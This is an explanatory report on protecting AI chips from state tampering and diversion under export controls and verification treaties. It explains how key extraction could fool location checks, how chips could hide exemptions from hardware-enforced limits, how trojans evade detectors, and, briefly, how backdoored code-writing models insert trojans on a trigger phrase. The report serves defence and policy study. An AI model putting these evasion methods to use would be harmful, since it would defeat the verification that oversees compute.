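# Securing the AI chip supply chain against tampering and diversion by states

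## How is an AI chip made, and what are the checks meant to stop?

AI chips are processors for training and running large AI models in data centres. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A large model needs thousands of these chips working together, and very few companies can make them, so governments that want some control over AI have taken an interest in them. The United States restricts their export, above all to China. Some researchers want to go further and propose an international agreement in which rival states would limit certain AI work and check each other's compliance by keeping track of the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one such system.

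Export controls and treaties both rely on a chip doing only what its documented design provides for and being where its owner reports it to be. A state could try to get around them by tampering, which means altering chips during design or manufacture, or by diversion, which means moving unaltered chips to a user or place that the rules do not allow. There are opportunities for both along the production line.

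### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its GPUs but relies on outside suppliers for every phase of manufacture, according to its *2026 Annual Report*. Its engineers use specialised design software, a market that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA lead, and fill parts of the chip with ready-made blocks from other firms, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Other AI chips have more than one designer. Broadcom works with Google on the TPU, and Marvell and Alchip support Amazon on its Trainium chip, according to *Methodology*, the notes to a dataset on chip components from the research group Epoch AI. Staff at any of these companies may be able to change a design before anyone outside sees it.

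The design work ends with the layout, a file that fixes the shape and position of every transistor and wire. Nvidia sends that file to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other firms. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, list the people who could alter it on the way: someone who intercepts the transfer, someone who breaks into the foundry's file storage or submission portal, or a foundry employee with access to intermediate files. Any one of them is enough, because the production line then copies the change into silicon. For their experiments, Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design was clean when it left the design firm, which an inspector from a rival state could not assume.

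Technicians use the layout to make masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. The chip plant, or fab, prints those patterns onto silicon wafers, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for the finest layers. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines. Anyone who alters a mask alters every wafer the fab prints with it. Nvidia's foundries are TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. Production can involve more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, up to 500 specialised chemicals, according to an OECD count cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. Outsiders also work inside the plant because the machines need service engineers, spare parts and constant adjustment.

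The foundry has the most freedom to tamper with a chip. Dorschel and colleagues concede that a wholly malicious foundry could do almost anything to the silicon, and that no practical defence exists against an attacker without limits, so they study a weaker one. A treaty inspector may not be able to assume a weaker attacker, because the suspect could be the government of the country where the fab is located.

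A finished wafer holds dozens of usable AI dies, the small rectangles that become individual chips. Epoch AI estimates that testing them and sawing the wafer apart takes one to four weeks. For the next step, advanced packaging, Nvidia uses a TSMC process called CoWoS, which mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a common base. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. Each stack can contain its own logic layer, so a buyer worried about tampering would have to trust the memory makers' circuits too. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more weeks. In the two to three months after the fab finishes, the processor goes from wafer to loose die to package, and it may change hands several times.

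Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test Nvidia's final products. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build them into racks, which cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google run. Other chips go through distributors and resellers. Nobody at this stage can change the circuits on the die, but workers can still replace the firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the chip), add a part to a circuit board, or take the chip. Governments have begun to place checks at this stage. In February 2026 the United States licensed Nvidia to ship small amounts of its H200 chip to specific Chinese customers, on condition that every unit first be inspected in the United States.

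### Tampering and diversion

Tampering can deceive either the buyer of a chip or the other parties to an agreement. A state might alter chips that it sells abroad so that it can read the buyer's data or switch off the buyer's machines in a crisis. The buyer then has every reason to help look for the backdoor. A state that has signed an agreement might also alter chips for its own use, so that a safeguard the agreement requires does not work. In that case the chips' owner takes part in the tampering, and only the other parties want the backdoor found.

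*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) studies circuits that would keep an AI chip locked unless its use is authorised. Its threat table includes a backdoor planted during design or manufacture to "circumvent or misuse" these circuits. The paper proposes auditing the final design, and cutting open and imaging a statistical sample of the finished chips. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would have to trust chips from the other's designers and manufacturers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists these untrusted supply chains among the unsolved obstacles to relying on security features inside AI chips, and says that extensive disclosure of designs and checks on hardware would "perhaps" deal with them.

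Diversion requires no engineering and usually begins with a lawful sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Setting up such a company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, but exposing one can take investigators years. Chips can also go missing before any sale. A fab could run wafers that never appear in its accounts, or a packaging plant could report good dies as scrap, leaving export officials with no customer to vet.

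Tampering and diversion need different checks. Inspectors cannot find a hidden circuit by counting chips, or detect diverted shipments by imaging circuits. The two threats do overlap at one point, the mechanism used to verify a chip's identity remotely.

### Device keys and attestation

Anyone can copy a serial number, so it can't prove a chip's identity. A device key is a secret number inside the chip, mathematically paired with a public key that anyone may know. The chip uses its secret key to calculate a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key. A regulator with a list of public keys can therefore send a chip a random number, ask it to return the number signed, and conclude that the reply came from a holder of the right secret key. The number has to be new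 each time, or a cheat could record an old reply and play it back.

Attestation extends this to other facts. The chip computes and signs a short fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded, and the regulator compares this with the fingerprint of the approved version. CNAS notes that Google already uses similar hardware to confirm remotely that chips in its data centres are uncompromised.

Buyers can test whether these features work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI facilities, advises organisations to test a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery, to confirm that attestation produces valid cryptographic proofs and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. This is a sensible test for faults and crude fakes, but a chip with a competent backdoor would pass it, because the backdoor's maker would leave the normal functions intact.

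Location verification builds on the same signatures. A server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the sender must be close by. But the method measures the distance to whatever holds the key, which may not be the chip. If a smuggler extracts the key from a GPU in an approved country, loads it into an ordinary computer there, and ships the GPU abroad, the computer will keep replying promptly and correctly, and the regulator's records will still place the GPU in the approved country.

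A state can get the key by physically attacking the chip, or by tampering with it in advance to add a backdoor that reveals the key on request. Diversion makes a physical attack easier, because the state's engineers can take the chip apart in their own laboratory without time pressure. Scher and Thiergart treat key extraction as the main security problem for remote location checks. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, and they think it is unclear how well Nvidia has protected it. They guess that existing chips are "likely insecure" because the chips appear not to have been tested very rigorously, but they cite no case of a key being stolen. CNAS supports this guess by noting that manufacturers do not typically design commercial protections to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

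### What Scher and Thiergart propose

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation which holds that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. The report addresses the narrower question of how countries such as the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an agreement on AI development. Each would need to know where the AI chips are. Inspectors could count the chips in data centres, which works only if nobody has smuggled any away beforehand. Alternatively, the chips could attest to their own locations, which requires the manufacturer to build the mechanism correctly and without a backdoor. Both methods depend on a secure supply chain, and Scher and Thiergart suggest six measures to secure it.

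- Firms at the key points of the chain would register their production facilities with a central verifier, after a thorough study of which points are the real bottlenecks.
- Firms would document every transfer and every period of storage as components move along the chain. An international body and intelligence agencies would also follow major inputs such as EUV machines. Whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth following, Scher and Thiergart do not know.
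- Inspectors would visit fabs and monitor them continuously, with cameras, interviews with employees and audits of inventory. They would check that a plant has the capacity it declares, that it builds in whatever mechanisms the agreement requires, and that it makes and ships nothing unauthorised.
- The parties would share export controls on chip-making equipment, and on AI chips and their major components. The fewer countries that can make chips, the fewer need to take part.
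- Experts from each side would review chip designs for backdoors, under strict rules against leaking them.
- Inspectors would pick a small number of finished chips at random and confirm that they match the approved design.

Registration, record-keeping and export controls guard against diversion, while design review and testing guard against tampering. Only fab inspection directly addresses both, so access to the plants is the most valuable concession in the package and probably the hardest to obtain. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge a weakness in export controls, which is that a shared list appears difficult to maintain if a country later decides to abandon it.

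They want the whole system to hold up against a state that spends billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on evading verification. The checks should make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long, although they expect that weaker measures could still be useful in combination. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is mainly concerned with a clandestine non-state project with about $1 billion, and treats stopping a state as a more ambitious goal. A check can be adequate against one of these opponents and useless against the other, and most commercial security is designed for neither.

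Scher and Thiergart also rate how feasible each measure is. "High" means that they know of no major technological hurdle, and "medium" that some innovation is necessary but that fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. Inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs gets a "high" and would take less than a year to put in place. Tracking raw materials and component parts gets a "medium" and would take one to three years. Chips that destroy themselves when someone tampers with them also get a "medium" and would take one to five years. These estimates assume worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call that assumption very optimistic and say they have "low confidence in most of the feasibility estimates", which were quick and preliminary. The "high" for fab inspection therefore means that cameras and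 audits exist, and is not evidence that Taiwan, South Korea or China would let the inspectors in.

### Why follow the chips instead of searching for data centres

Scher and Thiergart do not think that looking for data centres by satellite would be easier than keeping track of millions of chips, chiefly because a cheat would not build a large data centre, whose power supply and cooling plant would make it conspicuous. Developers are learning to train a single model across several distant sites, so a training run that needs 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Even if the split made the run 30 per cent more expensive, a determined state could afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Some 500 data centres in the world already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a hidden cluster could sit inside one of them.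 Chips also become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that work per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, and at that rate the same computing would need only about 1.5 megawatts three years later.

They have two further reasons. Most data centres contain no AI chips, and some run a government's classified networks, so a rule opening all of them to inspectors would meet fierce resistance and mostly turn up irrelevant machines. Even a successful visit would end in counting AI chips, which are what the agreement is about. The supply chain is also narrow at its source, where they count fewer than 20 fabs making cutting-edge AI chips. They would still look for secret data centres, and think this might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the report keeps the same order of priority.

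The argument is persuasive about data centres, but it relies heavily on accurate chip accounting. If a state can hide any cluster of 5,000 chips once it has them, the system must not lose 5,000 chips. The smuggler in the Malaysian case moved nearly half that number in a single scheme, and about 42 schemes of that size would supply the whole 100,000-chip run.

Chips that left the factory before an agreement began are harder still to track. Scher and Thiergart put their number in the low millions in 2024 and knew of no central register. New chips would take more than a year to make up most of the world's computing power. Until then, inspectors would have to find the older chips through owners' reports, intelligence work and whistleblowers, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be less reliable than a count that starts at the factory.

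## What could a state hide in a chip, and has any state done it?

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. It has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the effect that follows. Until the trigger occurs, the chip works normally. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) distinguishes triggers that require several internal signals to take particular values at the same moment from those that require a counted sequence of events. Both can be extremely rare. If 64 signals have to match, random inputs will produce the trigger about once in 18 quintillion tries. Whoever planted the trojan knows the right input and can activate it in one try, but a tester trying a billion random inputs a second would need nearly 600 years on average.

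*TrojanLoC* (2025), which uses language models to look for trojans in chip designs, describes four types of payload. A payload can change what the chip computes, leak information, stop the chip from working, or degrade its performance. Some trojans have no trigger, such as a wire made slightly too thin so that it fails early.

"Backdoor" is a wider term, because it includes hidden access that the chip's own designer built in, perhaps for maintenance or on a government's orders. *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (Sahu, 2024) separates backdoors from ordinary flaws by intent. That is right in principle, but nobody can see intent by looking at a circuit, and a state planning a backdoor has good reason to make it look like a mistake. Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in processors from Intel and other firms, came from techniques for making the processors faster, but Maarten Bron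 of the security company Riscure remarks in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that some people may insist they are backdoors.

### Where a change could enter

In August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American systems, published a catalogue of threats to custom chips. The catalogue has 18 categories, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The entry points in the accompanying guidance run from design requirements to delivery, according to Rambus, a company that sells chip technology. Tampering at each of the main entry points, or in firmware, would leave different traces.

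| Point of entry | Kind of change | What an inspector could see |
|---|---|---|
| Bought-in design blocks | Hidden logic in a block that the chip's designer did not write | Unexplained logic, if the vendor discloses the block's source code |
| Design software | The software adds or alters logic while turning source code into gates and wires | A mismatch between the engineers' source code and the software's output |
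| Layout file | Someone edits the drawing after the designer has approved it | A mismatch between the approved file and the one the foundry used |
| Masks | An altered plate, or a second set for some of the wafers | A plate that does not match the layout, or records of extra plates |
| Wafer processing | Different chemical treatment of some transistors, or weaker wires | Often nothing in the layout or masks; only a close study of the chip itself |
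| Packaging | A substituted die, or an altered connection between dies | An unfamiliar part or connection, if the inspector opens the package |
| Firmware | A hidden function in the code | A fingerprint that differs from the approved version, unless the maker approved the backdoor |
| Transit and storage | Swapped chips, extra parts on a board or reloaded firmware | Broken seals, unfamiliar parts or gaps in the chain of custody |

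An inspector can look for tampering in the design software, the layout file and the masks by comparing one record with another. A change in wafer processing leaves no altered file, so the inspector has to look for evidence in the silicon itself.

Most specialists think it is easier to tamper with a chip's design than with its production. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, scores the danger at 10 when a malicious designer, manufacturer and integrator (who joins the design blocks together) collude. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The scale only ranks the combinations, so a 6 does not mean 60 per cent as much danger as a 10. Rekhi and colleagues reason that designers know which internal conditions are rare enough to serve as a trigger,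 while manufacturers have to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where it is easier to detect.

Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor that raises an intruder's privileges on a small processor. They added no circuitry, but swapped standard building blocks for others from the same library that compute the opposite result. *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2021) describes adding circuitry to a finished layout in little more than an hour. Perez and Pagliarini then had the chip manufactured, and the trojan leaked an encryption key from every sample they tested. They used an old 65-nanometre process, and an AI chip is much larger and denser, so the same work would probably take longer. Still, their result suggests that getting access to the layout file is a bigger obstacle than modifying it.

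Sahu reports a consensus that masks and wafers are less practical targets because an attacker needs access to many processes. That access is easier to get if a government can give orders to the designer, the foundry and the testing company at once. Huawei's AI chips come close to that case because the Chinese foundry SMIC makes them. American designers depend on a foundry in Taiwan, so the US government would need foreign help to control the whole production process.

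A change to the design goes into every chip of that model, but a foundry can choose to alter just some of them. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a foundry that uses a separate mask to put a trojan into a small part of a batch. This makes sense when the expected gain exceeds the cost of the extra masks, which a state could easily afford.

According to Rambus, the NSA's new guidance deals mainly with single-die packages, and multi-chip packages and firmware are outside its main scope. The guidance therefore covers AI chips only in part, because they are packaged with stacked memory and run firmware.

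### What a backdoor would be worth in an AI chip

NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) rates an attack on a chip by its cost and its usefulness to the attacker. The most useful attacks disable or take over a chosen system on command. Making a chip wear out early is much less useful, because the attacker cannot decide when it fails. For an AI chip, usefulness also depends on how many altered chips the attacker needs.

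A state that wants to copy a rival's AI model needs its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. A trillion weights at one byte each come to 8 trillion bits. Perez and Pagliarini's trojan leaks its key through the chip's power consumption, and hidden channels of this kind can be very slow. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would take about four minutes to leak, and the weights would take about 250,000 years. A sensible attacker would use the trojan to steal a key or take control of the machine, and then send the weights out over the ordinary network. One altered chip could be enough if it handles the right key in the right data centre. But the foundry may not know where a given chip will end up, so the attacker might alter many in the hope that one reaches the right place.

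To switch off a rival's chips in a crisis, a state would have to compromise far more of them, because operators of large data centres replace failed chips all the time and would barely notice the loss of a few. The attacker must also get the trigger to the chips, for example by hiding it in data the chips will process. A shutdown date built into the chips needs no such trigger, but the attacker can't postpone it if the crisis comes late. The NSA classes such timers among "blind" attacks, the least useful kind. A shutdown would probably work only once, since the victims would stop trusting any chip from the same source. Suspicion alone has already led Chinese regulators to question Nvidia about backdoors, which Nvidia denies putting in its chips.

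Under an international agreement, a state might want its chips to attest that they are running approved software while they do forbidden work. If every chip has its own device key, a stolen key can be used to impersonate only that chip, so the state needs a working backdoor in each chip it wants to misuse. A key that certifies many chips is a much better target. If a backdoor in one machine at the manufacturer exposed the key that certifies all the device keys, the state could create any number of fake chip identities that would pass as genuine.

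The state might also exempt its own chips from a hardware-enforced limit, such as a cap on how many of them may work together. The chips would obey the cap until they received a secret command. To use 100,000 chips in a forbidden training run, the state would need the exemption in nearly all of them. If it puts the exemption in the design, its exported chips will have it too, and foreign laboratories can take those apart at leisure. If its foundry uses separate masks for domestic chips, the exports won't have the exemption, but tens of thousands of altered chips will remain in the country. Inspectors who opened a few domestic chips at random would probably pick an altered one, but whether they recognised it would depend on how well imaging and testing work.

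Treaty inspectors have an advantage over a company guarding its model weights because they are mostly looking for altered chips in bulk, while the company may have to find a single one.

### What states are known to have done

No one has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan inserted at a fab. Schneier (2018), in *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level*, quotes a research abstract stating that no hardware trojans had been reported in practice. Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023) agreed in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, a study for a German federal agency, and Sahu found a "striking lack" of confirmed cases a year later. But states have tampered with electronics at other points in the supply chain.

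The nearest thing to an official admission about altered chips dates from the Cold War. Gus Weiss, an American official, recounts in *Duping the Soviets* that French intelligence obtained some 4,000 KGB documents in 1981 about a Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology. Weiss proposed feeding the programme defective goods. According to a passage from the CIA's archives, reproduced by the blog GrogNews (2011), "contrived computer chips found their way into Soviet military equipment". Nextgov's *Tech sabotage during the Cold War* (2004) adds that the chips would pass acceptance tests and fail sporadically later. Weiss had first-hand knowledge, but Nextgov also reports that the project left no written memoranda. Neither account explains how the chips were altered, so they may have been trojans or just defective chips.

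A more recent possible case comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The New York Times reported from them in September 2013 that the NSA had found ways into some encryption chips, either by working with chipmakers to insert backdoors or by exploiting existing flaws. Only the first would be tampering, carried out through the chip's design. In 2012, two British researchers, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods, reported a backdoor in a programmable chip for military use. Its manufacturer denied having designed one, and other specialists thought it more likely to be a leftover testing feature than sabotage.

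The evidence is much better where a state controlled the maker of the device. In February 2020, drawing on an internal CIA history, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the Swiss company Crypto AG in 1970. The company sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries, and its owners could break the encryption on many of the machines. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known of the foreign involvement since 1993. The weakness was in the encryption method, so a buyer could have compared a machine with the maker's design without finding any discrepancy.

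A backdoor can also enter through a technical standard. Encryption depends on random numbers, and in 2006 NIST approved a method of generating them called Dual_EC, which NSA had promoted. It relies on two published constants. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could also hold a secret number that makes the output predictable. In 2013 the press reported, again from Snowden's documents, that NSA had written the weakness into the standard. NIST then advised against using the method and later withdrew it. The mathematics, which anyone can check, proves that a backdoor was possible, but NSA has never confirmed that it kept the secret number. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that an intruder had replaced one of the constants, which shows how a backdoor built for one state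 can end up serving somebody else.

The NSA has also altered equipment on its way to the customer. An internal newsletter from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes and photographs staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing surveillance implants and sending the packages on. This is strong evidence of implants in finished devices, but it gives no sign that anyone changed a chip during manufacture.

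The most violent case is also among the best documented. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah exploded, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. Israel's prime minister acknowledged that November that he had approved the pager operation. According to a Reuters investigation, the explosive was inside the battery packs, and Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners without finding it. Again, the attack did not require altering any chips. It worked because Israel had entered the supply chain as the seller and because Hezbollah was checking for a cruder device.

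Bloomberg's story about Supermicro does not belong with these cases. In October 2018 it reported that Chinese spies had arranged for tiny extra chips to be put on the company's server motherboards, and that the altered boards had reached almost 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Department of Homeland Security said they had no reason to doubt the denials. No technical evidence has since been made public, though Bloomberg has stood by its reporting. Even if the story is true, it describes an extra part on a circuit board, not a change inside a processor.

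No fab trojan has been confirmed, and Sahu offers four explanations: trojans are hard to detect, attackers gain too little for the risk, a backdoor can pass for an accident, and companies are reluctant to disclose what they find. If the risk deters attackers, there may be few trojans or none, but the other three explanations are reasons that existing trojans could go unconfirmed. The record can't establish whether fab trojans exist, especially since few buyers ever take a chip apart to check. It does show that states will spend years corrupting a supply chain when they want something badly enough, and that the proven cases so far have used easier routes than the fab.

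### Cheaper ways to the same end

NSA's 2022 scheme gives an idea of how much effort different attacks take. Attacks in the lowest tier need one easy point of access, such as a network connected to the internet, and up to about six person-years of specialist work. Those in the middle tier may need a difficult point of access, such as an employee with a security clearance, and up to 50 person-years. The top tier covers national programmes that penetrate several well-protected places. An attack in which a corrupt foundry worker edits one file may fall below the top tier, so effort alone does not explain why no fab trojan has been proven.

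Timing and deniability probably matter more. A spy who edits a layout must wait months for the chips to come out of the fab and reach the right customer. Dorschel and colleagues point out that nobody can patch or remove the change after that. This hurts the victim, but it also leaves evidence that the attacker can't withdraw. Firmware is quicker to change, and a flaw in it is easier to pass off as a programmer's error. MITRE's *ASIC With Malicious Functionality*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, rates the likelihood of malicious functions in a custom chip as low and their severity as high.

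An attacker can get far with firmware. In August 2026 the security company VulnCheck disclosed a backdoor in routers from the Chinese brand Zbtlink, according to WaterISAC's *Backdoor Identified in Chinese-Made Zbtlink Router Firmware* (2026). The maker had installed it at the factory, and VulnCheck estimates that at least 100,000 affected routers are in use. The routers regularly contacted a server in China and could take instructions from it, as DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (2026) reports. No public evidence shows that anyone used the backdoor against customers, or that a state ordered it. Ordinary hacking can also be enough. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint government advisory, describes Chinese state hackers targeting the large backbone routers of telecommunications companies. A state that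 wants a model's weights could also recruit an employee who already has permission to read them.

These alternatives work less well against an agreement with competent inspectors. If a chip refuses firmware without a valid signature, and inspectors have read the source code of the signed firmware, a state that wants to cheat has to find a flaw they missed, steal a key or change the silicon. Each easier method that an agreement blocks makes a trojan more attractive, so the clean record so far is a poor guide to how states would behave under one. Trojans may also be getting easier to make. *CITADEL* (2026) notes that making them by hand is slow and that each has to suit a particular design. It uses language models to automate the work so that people who build detectors have more examples to practise on, but an attacker could use the same method.

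## Can a chip design be checked before manufacture?

Inspectors who catch a trojan in the design before manufacture do not have to search thousands of finished chips for it. A design is also easier to examine than silicon, because a reviewer can follow any signal on a screen. But an AI chip's design is enormous, and a well-made trojan does nothing unusual until it is triggered.

### What reviewers would receive

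Engineers describe most of a chip in source code that resembles a computer program. The source code specifies the registers, which store values, and the logic that calculates their next values. Design software translates the source code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them, and then into the layout. Reviewers would also need the firmware's source code.

| File | What reviewers can learn from it | What they cannot learn from it |
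|---|---|---|
| Source code | What each block is for, where secret keys travel, which logic has no evident purpose | What the design software added or changed |
| Netlist | Every gate, including those in bought-in blocks | What the engineers intended, since most names and all comments are gone |
| Layout | The exact shapes that the fab should print, including any extra or swapped cells | What the fab does with the file |
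| Firmware source code | Which commands the chip accepts and from whom, and how it checks signatures | Whether a hidden circuit overrides the firmware |

People are good at noticing logic that serves no purpose, but nobody can read a whole AI chip, since one like Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. The H100 contains more than a hundred copies of the same core, so reviewers could study one and have a program confirm that the others match. They could also start with the small blocks that hold the device key, check firmware signatures and enforce any limits in the agreement. Checking only those blocks would miss a trojan elsewhere, such as in a memory controller that can read everything the chip processes.

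Hardware hacking competitions give some idea of what reviewers can find. The organisers plant flaws in the source code of OpenTitan, a public design for a small security chip, and teams hunt for them. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe flaws found by several methods in three of these events. Simulation exposed a block that failed to erase its encryption keys. An automatic check for coding errors led to the discovery of a bypassed integrity test, and a language model spotted a setting that disabled a defence against key theft. They conclude that no single method is enough, and that examining a large chip exhaustively by hand is impractical in the time a competition allows. Treaty reviewers might have months, but their chip would be far bigger, and its designers might be hiding something.

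### Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

Before manufacture, engineers simulate a chip by feeding inputs to a software model and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. This works well for ordinary design mistakes, which tend to show up in normal use. It fails against a trojan that activates only on one particular 64-bit value, since trying every value at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

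A thousand machines, each trying a billion values a second, could test every value of a 64-bit trigger in seven months. But an attacker can easily use a longer trigger, and each extra bit doubles the work. A 128-bit trigger would take the same machines about 10^19 years. A billion tries a second is also optimistic for a simulation of a large chip. At a million a second, one machine would need 585,000 years to test every 64-bit value.

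Reviewers can do better by recording which parts of the circuit never become active during testing, and then reading those parts. Paria and colleagues gave a list of these parts to a language model, which wrote tests aimed at them. This kind of search found, among other things, a random-number source whose failure alarms someone had disabled. But many legitimate circuits also stay inactive during testing, such as those that handle rare errors. An attacker can also evade the search by building the trigger from signals that are each often active but rarely coincide.

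### Proofs and comparisons

Formal verification checks a design without trying inputs one by one. The reviewer writes down a property, for example that no part of an encryption key ever reaches a register that ordinary software can read. A proving program treats the circuit as a set of equations and looks for any solution that breaks the property. If a 64-bit trigger opens a path to the key, the program can work backwards from the leak to find the trigger value, often quickly. Paria and colleagues used a related method, which tracks where information can flow, to find a path that exposed parts of a key in this way.

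The difficulty grows with the circuit, because the program has to account for every state the registers could be in. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) lists further limits: writing complete properties takes a lot of work, many methods need a trusted reference, and a failed check may not show which gates caused the failure. An attacker can also make the proof harder. If the trojan activates only when the cryptographic hash of an input has a certain value, finding that input means reversing the hash, which is infeasible. A sound proving program would then stop without an answer. Reviewers should never treat that result as a pass, and should investigate the block.

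A proof also covers only the properties that somebody thought to write. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Caliptra, an open design for the security block inside data-centre chips. Its firmware accepted certain commands without checking that the sender was permitted to give them. The flaw caused no crash, and only someone who knew which senders the chip should trust could see it. For an AI chip under an agreement, reviewers might require that the device key never leaves its block, that unsigned firmware never runs, and that nothing can switch off a required limit. A design containing the trojan that Perez and Pagliarini built could satisfy all of these requirements, because the trojan leaks a key through power consumption, which is not a signal in the netlist.

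People also make mistakes when they write properties. *CHARGE* (2026) uses a language model to write properties from a public catalogue of hardware weaknesses. When its developers tried it on competition designs, they found three errors in human-written properties and one undocumented flaw.

Comparing one design stage with the next is a more modest use of proof, and it scales better. A program can match the registers in the source code with those in the netlist, then prove that the logic between registers computes the same thing in both for every input. Another program can reconstruct the circuit from the layout and compare it with the netlist. Chip companies routinely do both to catch errors. These comparisons would also show treaty reviewers a trojan that the design software had inserted, provided that the same software did not do the comparing. Each state could therefore run its own comparison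 program. Some proving programs can also write out each step of a proof, so that a program small enough for reviewers to read in full can check it.

Comparison cannot detect a trojan that is already in the source code, because the software will carry it through every stage. This is a particular problem with bought-in blocks. According to Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, vendors commonly deliver these as finished netlists, so reviewers see the gates without an explanation of what they do. An agreement could require vendors to disclose the source code, but many vendors are in third countries and sell to competitors of the chip's designer. AI coding tools can also introduce trojans. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) deals with code-writing models that an attacker has corrupted so that they add a trojan when an engineer's request contains a certain phrase. The engineer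 would then unknowingly submit malicious source code.

### AI tools for checking designs

AI tools can examine much more of a design than people can, and some score well in tests. Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *TROJAN-GUARD*, report that 98.66 per cent of their detector's alarms were correct and that it caught 92.30 per cent of the trojans. However, they tested it on a dataset they had made themselves, and a state would not limit itself to trojans like those in it. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), an overview of the field, describes an automated attacker called TrojanGYM, which keeps restructuring a trojan until a detector misses it. It got past detectors that use graph neural networks, as Thorat's does, 83 per cent of the time.

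The best comparison between teams comes from a 2025 contest that the design-software company Cadence organised. Contestants received 60 unfamiliar netlists, 40 with a trojan and 20 without. Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026), in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, report that the top five teams correctly classified 70 per cent of the clean designs. The paper's own program, LoRD, correctly classified 19 of the 20. On a chip with 1,000 clean blocks, a 30 per cent false-alarm rate would leave reviewers with 300 blocks to investigate needlessly, and a 5 per cent rate would leave them with 50.

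LoRD also located the trojans' gates almost perfectly, but it consists of hand-written rules for the ten types of trojan that the organisers had published in advance. Some of the rules even depend on the wire names in the netlist. The result shows that a known trojan remains recognisable after design software has rearranged it, which is useful if states reuse old trojans, but it provides almost no evidence about whether new ones can be detected. When the same researchers instead trained a language model on the contest's examples, the model did badly at picking out the trojans' gates.

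Popryho and colleagues search for trojans with a program that learns what is normal within a design and ranks every gate by how much it stands out, without assuming any particular trojan. The largest design they tried had 9.87 million simplified gates, 171 of them belonging to trojans. The top 10 per cent of the ranking included all but 17 of the 171. Missing those 17 hardly matters, because a reviewer who recognises one part of a trojan can trace the rest. But the top 10 per cent contains 987,000 gates, and checking them at a minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Popryho and colleagues put the largest modern chips at tens of billions of gates, over a thousand times as many as in the design they tested. The method also does not cover changes to the layout or to individual transistors.

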